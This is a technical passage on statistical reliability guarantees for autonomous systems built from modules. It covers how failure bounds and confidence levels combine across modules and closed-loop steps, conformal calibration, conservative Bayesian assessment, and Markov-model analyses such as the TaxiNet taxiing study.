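The engineer has to divide δ among the settings, but not among the risks. An unacceptable setting exceeds the limit for at least one risk, and it can pass only if it passes the test for that risk. With 20 possible thresholds for each of two modules, there are 400 settings, and a Bonferroni split of δ = 5% gives each a confidence error of 0.0125%. Showing that a setting fails on at most 5% of runs then takes 176 runs without a failure, instead of 59.

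Testing the settings in a fixed order avoids having to divide δ among them. The engineer orders the settings in advance, starting with those most likely to pass, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. The method certifies an unacceptable setting only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ. However, a single unlucky failure early in the order prevents all later settings from being certified, even good ones.

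### Passing thresholds through a program

When modules are components of a program, calibration can follow the program's structure. In Bastani's statistical sketching, the programmer writes a program with blanks for the thresholds and attaches a requirement to each blank. An algorithm then uses labelled data to fill in the blanks.

The requirement has to specify which inputs the failure probability is measured over. Suppose a network must recognise people in images with a failure probability of at most 5%, and only 4% of images contain a person. If all images count, a network that never recognises anyone meets the requirement. Bastani therefore lets the programmer limit the failure rate among images that contain people, although this takes more data if such images are rare.

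A program may use the same network many times. To count the people in a list of up to N images, Bastani calibrates the network with ε/N and δ/N, so that the union bound covers all N uses. The network can fail on any image, so ε must be divided, but dividing δ is unnecessary because all N uses share one threshold from a single calibration. With N = 10 and overall ε and δ of 5%, setting the threshold at the largest calibration score requires 1,058 images of people if the programmer divides δ, and 598 otherwise. Scoring each list by its worst image would require 59 labelled lists.

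Compositional conformal prediction applies a similar idea to neurosymbolic programs, which combine neural networks with ordinary code. Each network returns a set of possible answers, and the program computes with these sets. For example, suppose a program counts how many of ten images contain a person. If the network returns only "person" for seven images and both "person" and "no person" for two, the program returns a count of seven to nine. The final set contains the right answer whenever every network's set does, so the sum rule bounds its failure probability. Engineers can calibrate each network once and reuse it in many programs. But the sets may become very wide in a long program, because each step has to allow for every combination of possible inputs.

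For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *CompCPZ* (2026) calibrates each type of elementary action separately, on its own data, and uses the union bound for a plan that combines several. According to the paper's formula, keeping the coverage for each action within ±ρ of its target at confidence 1 − β requires ln(2/β)/(2ρ²) samples, which is 738 for ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula comes from a general inequality that holds for all possible thresholds at once, so it requires many more samples than the binomial sum. With the binomial sum, 79 samples and a threshold at the fourth-largest score are enough for at least 90% coverage with 96% confidence.

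### What joint calibration requires

Joint calibration requires a score for every module on every run. Recording perception on one road and control on another doesn't show how often the two modules' largest errors coincide. If a supplier provides only a threshold with its ε and δ, the engineer has to use the sum rule for that module.

The engineer must also fix the scales, or the order of the modules for joint tolerance limits, before seeing the calibration scores. If the engineer instead divides each module's errors by its own largest error in the 59 runs, the largest scaled error is exactly 1, and each module's threshold is its largest observed error. In the worst case, where the modules make their largest errors on different runs, the confidence in 95% joint coverage then falls from 95% to 80% for two modules and 57% for three. Choosing the scales on a separate set of runs avoids this.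 Scales may also vary from run to run, like the spreads of Bray and Cheng, as long as they depend only on information available before the true errors are known.

If one module changes, the distribution of the largest scaled error changes too, so the old joint threshold loses its guarantee. With separate thresholds, the engineer recalibrates only the new module. Suppose the engineer replaces the perception network, and the test costs are again 1, 1 and 100 units for perception, planning and control. Under the split budgets, recalibration takes 244 perception runs and costs 244 units. Joint calibration takes only 59 runs, but each run includes all three modules, so it costs 6,018 units. If the planning and control scores do not depend on the perception output, the engineer can avoid most of this cost by running the new network on the stored sensor data from the old runs and recomputing the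 largest scaled errors. This works only if those runs were not used to develop the new network.

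## Can failure probability and confidence be merged into one number?

A client who must include the car's software in a wider safety case may want one failure probability instead of a pair (ε, δ). If the engineer set a module's threshold from calibration data, that number is the probability of a violation averaged over both the draw of the calibration data and the module's use. If the module was already fixed when testing began, there is nothing comparable to average over, and a single number requires a degree of belief about the violation probability p.

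### Averaging over calibration and use

Suppose a calibration procedure produces a threshold with violation probability at most ε, at confidence 1 − δ. Before the engineer draws the calibration data, the violation probability is itself random, because different data would give a different threshold. Call it V. With probability at least 1 − δ, V is at most ε. Otherwise it could be anything up to 1. Therefore

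average of V ≤ (1 − δ) · ε + δ · 1 = ε + δ(1 − ε).

This average is the probability that a freshly calibrated module violates its specification on its next run, so the merged bound is a marginal guarantee. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the same result for coverage, showing that average coverage is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). Their proof works for any rule that turns calibration data into a threshold. No smaller bound on the failure probability follows from ε and δ alone, because a procedure could have probability δ of producing a threshold that every run exceeds.

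For several modules, the union bound adds the merged figures, so the probability that at least one module violates its specification is at most Σε + Σδ, regardless of how the modules and their calibration data depend on one another. The residual r is added to this bound, as before.

### A threshold at the largest of 1,000 scores

Suppose the engineer sets the perception threshold at the largest of 1,000 calibration scores. The failure bound is then 0.30% at 95% confidence. Merging the two gives 5.3%, which is a poor result because nearly all of it is the 5% from δ.

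A smaller δ helps, but it makes ε larger. With n calibration runs, ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), so the merged figure is 1 − (1 − δ) · δ^(1/n). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice, δ = 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 runs this is about 0.1%, with ε = 0.69%, and the merged figure falls to 0.79%.

A direct argument gives a much better bound. The 1,000 calibration runs and the next run are 1,001 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the largest score. The next run exceeds the threshold only if its score is the largest, which has probability 1/1,001, or about 0.10%. Calafiore shows more generally that if the threshold leaves r of the n calibration scores above it, the average violation probability is (r + 1)/(n + 1). A threshold at the second-largest score would give 0.20%.

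The merged bound is so much larger because it is calculated as if every run failed in the 5% of calibrations where V exceeds 0.30%. V averages only 0.40% in those calibrations.

Marginal guarantees for several modules also add up. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses this to combine two sets of candidate labels for an image. If the sets miss the true label with probabilities of at most α₁ and α₂, the labels common to both miss it with probability at most α₁ + α₂. The sum has no confidence term. For the car, with 1,000 calibration runs for each module, the possible figures are:

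| Method | One module | Three modules |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the bounds at 95% confidence | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Merge the bounds at the best δ | 0.79% | 2.4% |
| Use the marginal guarantees directly | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The merged bound is still useful when a supplier states only ε and δ, not how it calibrated the module. An engineer who knows the number of calibration runs and the rank of the threshold should use the direct figure.

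### How far one module can be from the average

The 0.10% is an average over calibrations, and the module in the car comes from only one of them. When the threshold is the largest of 1,000 scores, the module's failure probability V exceeds v with probability (1 − v)^1000. V is therefore above 0.10% in 37% of calibrations, above 0.30% in 5% and above 0.46% in 1%.

For three modules with independent calibration data, the violation probabilities add up to more than 0.30% in about 42% of cases. With 95% confidence, their sum is at most 0.63%. The pooled bound of 0.30% at 95% confidence does not apply here because it requires margins fixed before the tests. When a threshold is set at the largest observed score, no score in its own calibration data can exceed it, so the lack of violations in that data is no evidence about the threshold.

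Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this spread on images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images to recognise nine types of tissue, then calibrated it many times on separate small sets. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels returned for an image should contain the right one 90% of the time. Averaged over calibration sets, coverage was above 90%, as expected from the theory. But with ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. This is close to the theoretical probability of 0.85^10, or 19.7%, which applies because the usual rule selects the largest of the ten scores. With 200 images the predicted share is under 2%, and the shortfall disappeared in the experiment.

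Kladny and colleagues rightly conclude that the marginal guarantee can create an unjustified sense of safety when a hospital calibrates once and then treats many patients. They are too pessimistic, though, in arguing that calibration-conditional guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. With the exact binomial formula, Long and colleagues need 29 examples for 90% coverage at 95% confidence, although the threshold then has to be the largest score, so the classifier may return more labels per image. Ten examples are too few, since even setting the threshold to the largest score gives 90% coverage with only 65% confidence.

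The choice of formula matters more for small failure probabilities. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a simpler correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed frequency strays from its probability. With 1,000 calibration runs at 95% confidence, it cannot give a failure bound below about 4%, while the exact formula gives 0.30%. For a bound of 0.1%, Long and colleagues calculate that the Hoeffding version needs almost 1.5 million runs, about 500 times as many as the exact one. An engineer who finds that the two-number guarantee requires too many runs should therefore check which formula it uses before settling for an average.

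A client who receives only a marginal figure can still derive a failure bound and confidence level from it, but the bound is loose. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. An average of 0.10% therefore implies a failure bound of 2.0% at 95% confidence. This is almost seven times the exact bound of 0.30%, because Markov's inequality uses only the average and not the shape of the distribution.

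### One calibration or many

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 cars, and each drives 1,000 runs. In one plan, every car sets its perception threshold from its own 1,000 independent calibration runs. In the other, the manufacturer calibrates once and copies the threshold to every car. Both plans have a marginal guarantee of 0.10%, so the expected number of violations over the fleet's 10 million runs is about 10,000 in either case.

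With separate calibrations, good and bad thresholds average out across the fleet, and the total will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500. The average is then enough for an operator or insurer concerned with the total, but not for every owner, because about 500 of the cars have a violation probability above 0.30%.

When every car uses a copy of the same threshold, calibration error does not average out across the fleet, however many cars are made. The total is below about 7,000 half of the time, but there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 30,000. If a regulator limits the fleet's total, the manufacturer needs the calibration-conditional guarantee, with its separate δ.

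Similarly, the adaptive cruise control paper uses a calibration-conditional guarantee because its controller relies on one calibration data set throughout operation. The package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) offers both kinds of guarantee and lets the user choose.

### A module that was fixed before the tests

The averaging argument fails for a module with fixed margins. Recalibrating a threshold changes the threshold and therefore the violation probability, but retesting a fixed module changes only the stated bound. If the module's failure probability p is 10%, it fails on 10% of runs whatever the tests showed, so a merged figure of 5.3% would be false.

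Without using beliefs, one can still bound the probability that a module passes the tests and then fails. If a module fails each run with probability p, the probability of 1,000 clean runs followed by a failure is (1 − p)^1000 · p. This is largest at p = 1/1,001, where it is 0.037%. A client who accepts only modules with 1,000 clean runs therefore has at most a 0.037% chance of accepting a given module and seeing it fail on the next run. This figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the client rejects the module, so it does not bound the failure probability of a module that has already passed.

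### The conservative Bayesian argument

An assessor can get a single number for a fixed module by describing their uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. But few assessors can specify a whole distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask what follows from the single belief that p is at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

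Many distributions fit that statement. The worst one puts all the belief as far to the right as the statement allows, with probability 1 − δ at p = ε and probability δ at p = 1. The probability of failure on the next run is the mean of the distribution, so it is at most

(1 − δ) · ε + δ = ε + δ − εδ.

The formula is the same as for the calibrated threshold, but here it averages over the assessor's beliefs about one module. These numbers can also be added across the modules of a series system, whether or not the assessor thinks the modules' failures are related.

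This problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in its primary protection system was originally required to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. After a wider review that took account of a simpler secondary system, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues recall an argument that was roughly that the assessors could treat the weaker figure as true because they were reasonably confident of the stricter one. According to the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. No claim made this way can be smaller than δ, so Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative to be useful on its own.

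A few further clean runs change this. One clean run rules out p = 1, and longer clean sequences make large values of p improbable. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that p is at most 0.05%. The worst-case failure probability is 1.05% before any further tests, 0.30% after one clean run, 0.057% after 50 and 0.050% after 1,000. For the car's pair of 0.30% and 5%, their equations give 5.3% before any new runs, 0.48% after ten clean ones and 0.32% after a hundred. The runs have to be new because the original 1,000 were already used to form the belief.

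The figure never falls below ε, however many clean runs follow, because the worst case puts most of the belief exactly at ε. The assessor can get a lower figure by also giving some probability to the module having no faults. In the same example, if that probability is 50%, the figure after 1,000 clean runs is 0.019% instead of 0.050%. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find a belief that the module has no faults easier to justify than one about extremely small failure probabilities, because a simple design and formal verification are direct evidence for the absence of faults.

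A merged number also applies to one run only. Suppose the assessor of the car's perception module wants the probability of 100 runs without a violation. Treating 5.3% as the failure probability of each run gives 0.4%. The worst distribution consistent with the belief gives 0.95 · (1 − ε)^100, or 70%, because most of the 5.3% comes from the possibility that the module fails every time. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating the merged number as a per-run failure probability, which is far too pessimistic here. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of future runs, given past successes and failures and the assessor's probabilities for several ranges of p. They stress that conservatism depends on the claim, because the worst distribution for one claim is generally not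 the worst for another.

These results also assume independent test runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, under some weak prior beliefs, a conservative assessor's confidence in a bound must eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate.

### Can a confidence level serve as a belief?

The Bayesian argument starts from a degree of belief of 1 − δ, but a test campaign yields a confidence level of 1 − δ. Morey and colleagues use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for treating the two as the same. They illustrate the difference with a procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval contains all real numbers, and otherwise it is empty. The procedure is right half the time, so its confidence level is 50%, but anyone who has seen the data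 knows whether the interval contains the mean.

The two readings nearly agree, however, when a test campaign is clean. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, compare them for a reactor protection system that must have a failure probability below 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the frequentist calculation requires 4,603 clean demands. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior, under which all values of p are equally plausible, needs 4,602 to be 99% sure. The requirements also differ by exactly one when there are failures. For the car, a uniform prior and 1,000 clean runs give a belief of 95.01% that p is at most 0.30%. A commentary on the article by Morey and colleagues likewise suggests that the distinction may make no practical difference when the prior is uninformative.

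The reply depends on whether the uniform prior is reasonable. A blog post about the article by Morey and colleagues describes a case where it is not. A study's 95% interval for an odds ratio, a measure of association, runs from 1.1 to 8.2, and a flat prior makes the high values look far more credible than they are in practice. For a well-engineered module, the uniform prior also gives high values too much weight, with a 99% probability that p is above 1%, but this errs on the safe side. Any prior that favours smaller values of p over larger ones leads to at least as much belief in the bound as the uniform prior does. The reading fails for an assessor who already has strong evidence against the bound. If a supplier's modules are known to fail on 0.4% of runs, the assessor's belief in a bound of 0.30% stays at zero even after a test campaign with no failures.

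An assessor who accepts the uniform prior doesn't need the merged bound. Under that prior, the probability of failure on the next run after n runs without failure is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. For the car's perception module, this is 1/1,002, or 0.10%, instead of 5.3%. The 5.3% bound is for an assessor who accepts the 95% belief but will not commit to a particular prior.

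In either case, the assessor can't drop δ and treat ε as the failure probability. Littlewood and Wright call this "dangerously misleading", because a 99% belief that the failure probability is at most 0.1% doesn't limit how bad the system is in the remaining 1%. In the worst case the overall failure probability is 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% limit.

### Confidence as a runtime estimate

Some engineers use "confidence" for a number that a system computes while it operates. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that is proved safe under certain assumptions, such as that it started in a suitable state and that its sensor noise stays within limits. Each assumption has a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, given the observations so far. If safety requires two assumptions, the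 simplest method is to multiply the two estimates, which treats the assumptions as independent.

This runtime confidence belongs to the failure layer. It can change from one moment to the next, whereas δ is fixed before the tests, so a runtime confidence of 90% cannot go into the sum rule as a δ of 10%. Its quality depends on calibration in a different sense, which is that the assumption should hold about 90% of the time when a monitor outputs 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error of the combined estimate, as a prediction of safety, is at most the sum of three terms. One is the combined monitor's calibration error, and the other two are upper bounds on how often the system stays safe even though the model or the assumptions do not fit.

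They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the product of two monitors predicted safety with an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the single monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the error was 0.11, which was no real improvement on the better of its two monitors. An error of more than ten percentage points may be acceptable for deciding when to switch to a backup controller, but it is far too large to support a failure bound of 0.30%. The calibration error also has to be estimated from a finite sample, so stating it as a guarantee requires its own δ.

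## How do the two layers behave over a closed-loop run?

A perception module estimates the distance to the car ahead, the controller acts on the estimate, the car moves, and the camera records a different scene. This cycle, called a closed loop, repeats many times in each run. If a guarantee covers only one step, the engineer has to add up the failure bound over all the steps of a run. The confidence error counts only once, because the guarantee relies on the same test data at every step.

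### Adding up over 100 steps

Suppose a run has 100 steps, and tests on 1,000 independent steps found no violation. The probability of a violation is then at most 0.30% per step, at 95% confidence. By the union bound, the probability of a violation during the run is at most 100 × 0.30%, or 30%.

The confidence stays at 95% because the tests produced one bound on one unknown number, p, and that bound is either true at every step or false at every step. An engineer who counted δ again at each of the 100 steps would get a confidence of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, which is far too pessimistic.

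If the engineer instead tests 1,000 whole runs and finds no violation, the bound is 0.30% per run, also at 95% confidence. This bound is much lower because 1,000 runs cover far more driving than 1,000 separate steps, which amount to only ten runs. Ten runs without a violation give a bound of 25.9%. The per-step bound gives the same figure for a whole run if violations at different steps are independent.

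A thousand runs contain 100,000 steps, but steps in the same run are not independent tests, so the engineer counts each run once. The resulting bound applies only to runs of the tested length or shorter.

The engineer does have to divide δ when each time step has its own threshold, because each threshold is a separate estimate that could be wrong. Suppose there are a hundred thresholds, and all of them must hold together on 95% of runs, at 95% confidence. Setting each threshold to the largest error recorded at its step then takes about 15,200 runs, compared with 59 for a single threshold on the largest scaled error of each run. As with a hundred separate modules, most of the increase comes from dividing ε, and only a factor of about 2.5 comes from dividing δ.

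### Which steps the data must represent

A per-step bound is valid for the mix of steps in the test data. To add it up over a run, the engineer needs test data in which each situation is as common as it is in operation. The engineer can get such data by running the complete loop 1,000 times and scoring perception at one randomly chosen step of each run. The bound then applies to the average violation probability over the 100 steps of a run, and multiplying this average by 100 gives the sum that the union bound requires.

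A new controller changes how often each situation occurs, even if perception stays the same. Suppose perception misjudges the distance in 0.1% of images when the gap to the next car is long, and in 1% when it is short. If the gap is short at 1% of steps, the average error rate is 0.109%. If a new controller follows more closely, so that the gap is short at half of all steps, the average rises to 0.55%. The sum over 100 steps rises from 10.9% to 55%, and a bound from the old data no longer applies.

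Separate bounds for each situation can remain valid after such a change. Neary, Samyal and colleagues use them in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) for an agent that crosses a labyrinth, with a separately trained policy for each room. They prove that a simple model of the route gives a valid lower bound on overall success if each policy reaches its exit with at least its stated probability from every permitted starting state. For a 95% chance of crossing five rooms, each policy needs a success probability of 98.98%. Retraining one policy may change where the next one starts, but the next policy's bound covers every permitted starting state.

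Those bounds are hard to obtain. Neary and colleagues estimate each policy's success from trial runs without giving a confidence level. To add a confidence level, an engineer would need a separate bound for each starting state, with its own share of δ. This works for a short list of starting states, but a continuous range requires a further assumption about how success varies between the tested states.

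### A Markov model of the loop

Adding up the probabilities of violations overestimates the risk of failure if the system can recover from a single error. Suppose a vehicle can be left of its lane's centre, at the centre or right of it, and perception misreads each position with probability at most 1%. The controller can correct the effect of one misreading, so the vehicle leaves its lane only after two in a row.

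Over 100 steps, the 1% misreading probabilities add up to 100%, which is useless as a bound. But a run contains at most one misreading on average and a failure requires two, so at most half of all runs can fail. Without an assumption about how misreadings are related across steps, 50% is the best possible bound.

A Markov model provides such an assumption. It consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the current state and not on how the system reached it. In the example, perception then misreads the current position with probability at most 1%, whatever happened at earlier steps. It misreads both steps in a given neighbouring pair with probability at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. There are 99 such pairs, so the run fails with probability at most 0.99%.

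The exact worst case is slightly lower. Let fₙ be the probability that n steps pass without two misreadings in a row, when every misreading has probability 1%. Then

fₙ = 0.99 · fₙ₋₁ + 0.01 · 0.99 · fₙ₋₂, with f₀ = f₁ = 1.

The first term covers sequences that end with a correct reading, and the second covers those that end with a correct reading followed by a misreading. For 100 steps, the recursion gives a failure probability of 0.98%. A lower misreading probability in any position could only reduce this figure, so the engineer does not need to know how often the vehicle is in each position.

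With a Bonferroni split, each of the three 1% limits must hold at 98.33% confidence for the result to hold at 95%. This requires 408 test images in each position, with no misreadings. The engineer divides δ by three rather than 100 because the model has only three unknown probabilities, however often the loop uses them.

The reduction from 50% to about 1% depends entirely on the Markov assumption. Suppose perception still misreads 1% of steps overall, but glare often lasts from one image to the next, so that each misreading has a 50% chance of being followed by another. About 22% of runs then fail. Tests on separately drawn images cannot reveal this clustering, because they contain no consecutive steps. The engineer would have to test on sequences of images or add the glare to the model's state.

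### Computing the worst case with FACT

In larger models, a misreading may be harmful in one state and harmless in another, so a computer has to search for the worst case. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, developed a method for this, and Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, turned it into a tool. FACT works in three main steps:

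1. Derive a formula for the system's failure probability in terms of the unknown transition probabilities.
2. Use the observed counts to compute confidence intervals for the probabilities of leaving each state.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of the formula within these intervals, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to 1.

If every interval contains its true probability, the true failure probability lies between the two values. FACT assumes that the data for different states are independent, so it uses the Šidák correction to divide the confidence among the groups of unknown probabilities.

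One of the tool's examples is a service that succeeded 3,747 times and timed out 125 times. After a timeout, the system retries with probability 10% and otherwise gives up. If x is the probability of a timeout, the probability of never succeeding is 9x / (10(1 − x) + 9x), or about 2.9% for these counts. The system may retry any number of times, but x is the only unknown, so the confidence interval for x can use the whole δ.

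FACT can also search for an unequal division of the confidence that gives a narrower final interval. For one web application, at least 2% of requests had to avoid two particular servers. With equal shares, the 95% interval for this proportion was 1.95% to 4.61%, which was too wide to establish whether the application met the requirement. After the search, the interval was 2.08% to 4.49%, and Calinescu and colleagues concluded that it did.

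That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the search chose the confidence shares after the counts were known. FACT's conservative intervals may compensate for this, but the proof does not guarantee that they do. Calinescu and colleagues recommend switching on the search when the required value falls inside the first interval, so the decision to search also depends on the data.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

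*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied FACT to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line, which puts it off the taxiway, or if it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line's direction.

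The researchers divided the positions into five bands and the headings into three. They then counted how often TaxiNet assigned each of 11,108 test images to the correct band. Such a count of true against estimated values is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, the results were:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
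| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the Markov model, these percentages replace the camera and the network, while fixed rules describe the controller and the aircraft's motion. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. TaxiNet misreads the aircraft's position or heading at the first step with probability 43%, so adding up the probabilities of a misreading at each step would give a useless bound after three steps.

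Under the model, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves is nevertheless only 0.91%. Nearly all of this comes from one sequence of errors. The aircraft turns right for no reason (26.6%), keeps that heading instead of turning back (19.9%), and then keeps it again (17.2%). These three probabilities multiply to 0.91%. Turning too far is more likely, at 1.7%.

These figures are calculated as if the observed percentages were exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used FACT to compute intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The model has eight groups of unknown probabilities, one for each position and heading band, so 95% confidence overall, shared equally, requires 99.36% for each group. In a rough calculation with normal-approximation intervals, the worst-case probability of leaving the taxiway rises from 0.91% to about 1.3%.

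Two shortcuts weaken the stated confidence, though probably not by much. The first is treating the eight groups as independent, as FACT requires, even though every image contributes to both a position count and a heading count. Even without independence, adding the confidence errors instead of multiplying the confidences still guarantees 94.9% confidence.

The other shortcut was to remove every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never estimated that an aircraft in the far left band was on the right side of the line. But there were only 398 images from that band, so the probability of this error could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. In the one case where the researchers could compare the intervals with and without such transitions, the difference was very small.

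A check on the network's internal activity rejected 17.9% of the images. After each rejection, the camera took another picture, up to a limit of ten failed checks in a row. With this check, the model's estimated probabilities fell to 0.40% for leaving the taxiway and 0.76% for turning too far, and the confidence intervals narrowed. The calculated probability of reaching the limit was around one in a million. But the model treats every new picture as an independent draw, which is doubtful for pictures taken moments apart in the same light.

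The main practical limit was computing time. The point estimates for a 30-step horizon took less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could not analyse more than the first three moves within two hours. An engineer can avoid FACT's large formula by working backwards from the last step and choosing the worst probabilities within the intervals at each state. This lets the probabilities change from step to step, so the bound is valid but may be looser. For the probability of ever reaching a failure state, Calinescu and colleagues cite a proof that letting the probabilities change does not alter the bound.

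### Changing light and a racing car

The TaxiNet analysis assumes that the test images are representative of those the system sees in operation. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides on the project, Pasareanu describes the result as an average-case analysis and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case. But an average over lighting conditions may not describe any actual run.

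In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore separated bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They used a separate confusion matrix for each condition to compute the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps. They assumed that the aircraft starts on the line and heading straight with probability at least 90%, and that other starts follow the worst-case distribution.

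| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Both sets of images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step, as if day and night could alternate from one image to the next. Including the lighting in the model's state makes the Markov assumption more plausible, and the results show how much information the pooled figure leaves out.

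Watson and colleagues also bound the risk over any number of stretches. Suppose one stretch fails with probability at most ε whenever its starting distribution meets a certain condition, and the distribution of surviving runs meets the same condition at the end. Then k stretches fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The stretches need not be independent, because ε covers every permitted starting distribution. With ε = 1% in bright light, the bound is 9.6% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. If bright and dark stretches can come in any order, ε is 30.6% and the bound is 84% for five stretches.

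The second case is a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from laser distance measurements. It fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment. From a good starting position, the worst-case probability of failure is 33.8% over four left turns, 6.9% over four right turns and zero over four straights, so a designer can see that left turns need the most work. For tracks made of straights and right turns in any order, the general bound on the probability of failure is 13% per segment, or 43% over four segments.

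The estimate of zero for straights holds for any number of straight segments, but the true probability may be higher. The test set had 1,000 simulated observations for each state in each type of segment. An error that never appeared among them could still have a probability as high as 0.30% at 95% confidence, and such small probabilities add up on a long track.

Watson and colleagues report no confidence intervals for either system. Getting a confidence level for the whole TaxiNet analysis would require dividing δ among 30 rows of probabilities, one for each of the 15 combinations of position and heading in each of the two lighting conditions. With an equal split, 95% confidence overall would require 99.83% confidence for each row.

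### Certificates that hold at every step

Sometimes the data support a claim with no failure probability. *Symbolic Abstractions with Guarantees* (Lavaei, 2023) studies networks of subsystems with unknown equations and no random noise. For each subsystem, the method builds a simplified model with finitely many states and a certificate that the model stays close to the real subsystem. With confidence 1 − β, the certificate holds for every state and input. An engineer can then design a controller for the simplified model and use it on the real system.

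A finite sample can support such a strong claim if the engineer knows how quickly the subsystem's behaviour can change between nearby states. The method draws random states and checks that the certificate's conditions hold there with a safety margin. Unless the sample is misleading, which has probability at most β, the conditions hold with this margin everywhere except in a small part of the state space. Because this part is small, every point in it is close to one where the conditions hold with the margin. If the conditions cannot change by more than the margin over that distance, they hold everywhere.

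Only the confidence layer then adds up across subsystems. The subsystems' certificates are all correct with confidence at least 1 − Σβ, by the same union bound as in the first step of the sum rule. The engineer must also check that disturbances die out as they pass from one subsystem to the next, but this is a calculation and adds nothing to either layer. The number of steps doesn't affect either layer, because a correct certificate covers every step of a run of any length.

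Lavaei's example is a ring of 100 refrigerated rooms for storing medicines, where each room's temperature affects its two neighbours. Each room's certificate uses 776 samples and has β = 0.01%, so the network's confidence is 99%. Sampling the rooms separately makes the total number of samples grow linearly with the number of rooms, whereas sampling the whole network at once would make it grow exponentially. With 10,000 rooms, the same β would reduce the network's confidence to zero. Keeping it at 99% would require a β of one in a million, but the number of samples per room grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

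The example illustrates the confidence sum, but its printed figures do not form a valid certificate. The certificate function is never below 18, but the conditions require its next value to be at most 17.9 when a room and its simplified model agree exactly. The theorem does not depend on these figures.

In practice, the weakest part of the guarantee is likely to be the limit on how quickly the behaviour can change. Lavaei suggests estimating this limit from data when the equations are unknown, but β does not cover an error in that estimate. All 100 rooms in the example follow the same equation, so an engineer who knew this could certify one room and reuse the result for the other 99, which would raise the network's confidence from 99% to 99.99%.

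## When does testing modules give a stronger claim than testing the whole system?

An engineer who can run the complete car doesn't need the rules for combining modules. If n independent whole-system runs all end safely, then with confidence 1 − δ the system's failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 0.30% for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence. The engineer doesn't have to divide ε or δ among modules. The bound also covers failures that no module causes, so there is no residual r to add.

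Module tests alone do not give a tighter bound than this. With 1,000 clean runs per module, the Bonferroni split gives 1.23%. Pooling the counts gives 0.30%, the same as the whole-system bound, but the engineer still has to add r. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* therefore uses the direct count when the user declares that a chain of AI agents ran end to end on the same missions, and otherwise uses data from the separate stages. If the user forgets the declaration, the bound is looser but still valid. A false declaration makes the bound invalid, and the error can't be detected from the data.

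Module testing therefore needs some other advantage, such as cheaper tests, proofs, redundancy or the reuse of old results after a change.

### Cheaper tests

Suppose again that a perception or planning run costs 1 unit, a control run costs 100, and running all three together costs 102. The client's target of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 whole-system runs, or 30,498 units. Pooled module tests take 300 runs of each module, or 30,600 units, and the cheapest plan with divided budgets costs 50,472. The low cost of perception and planning runs saves nothing here, because the control run accounts for 100 of the 102 units in a whole-system run.

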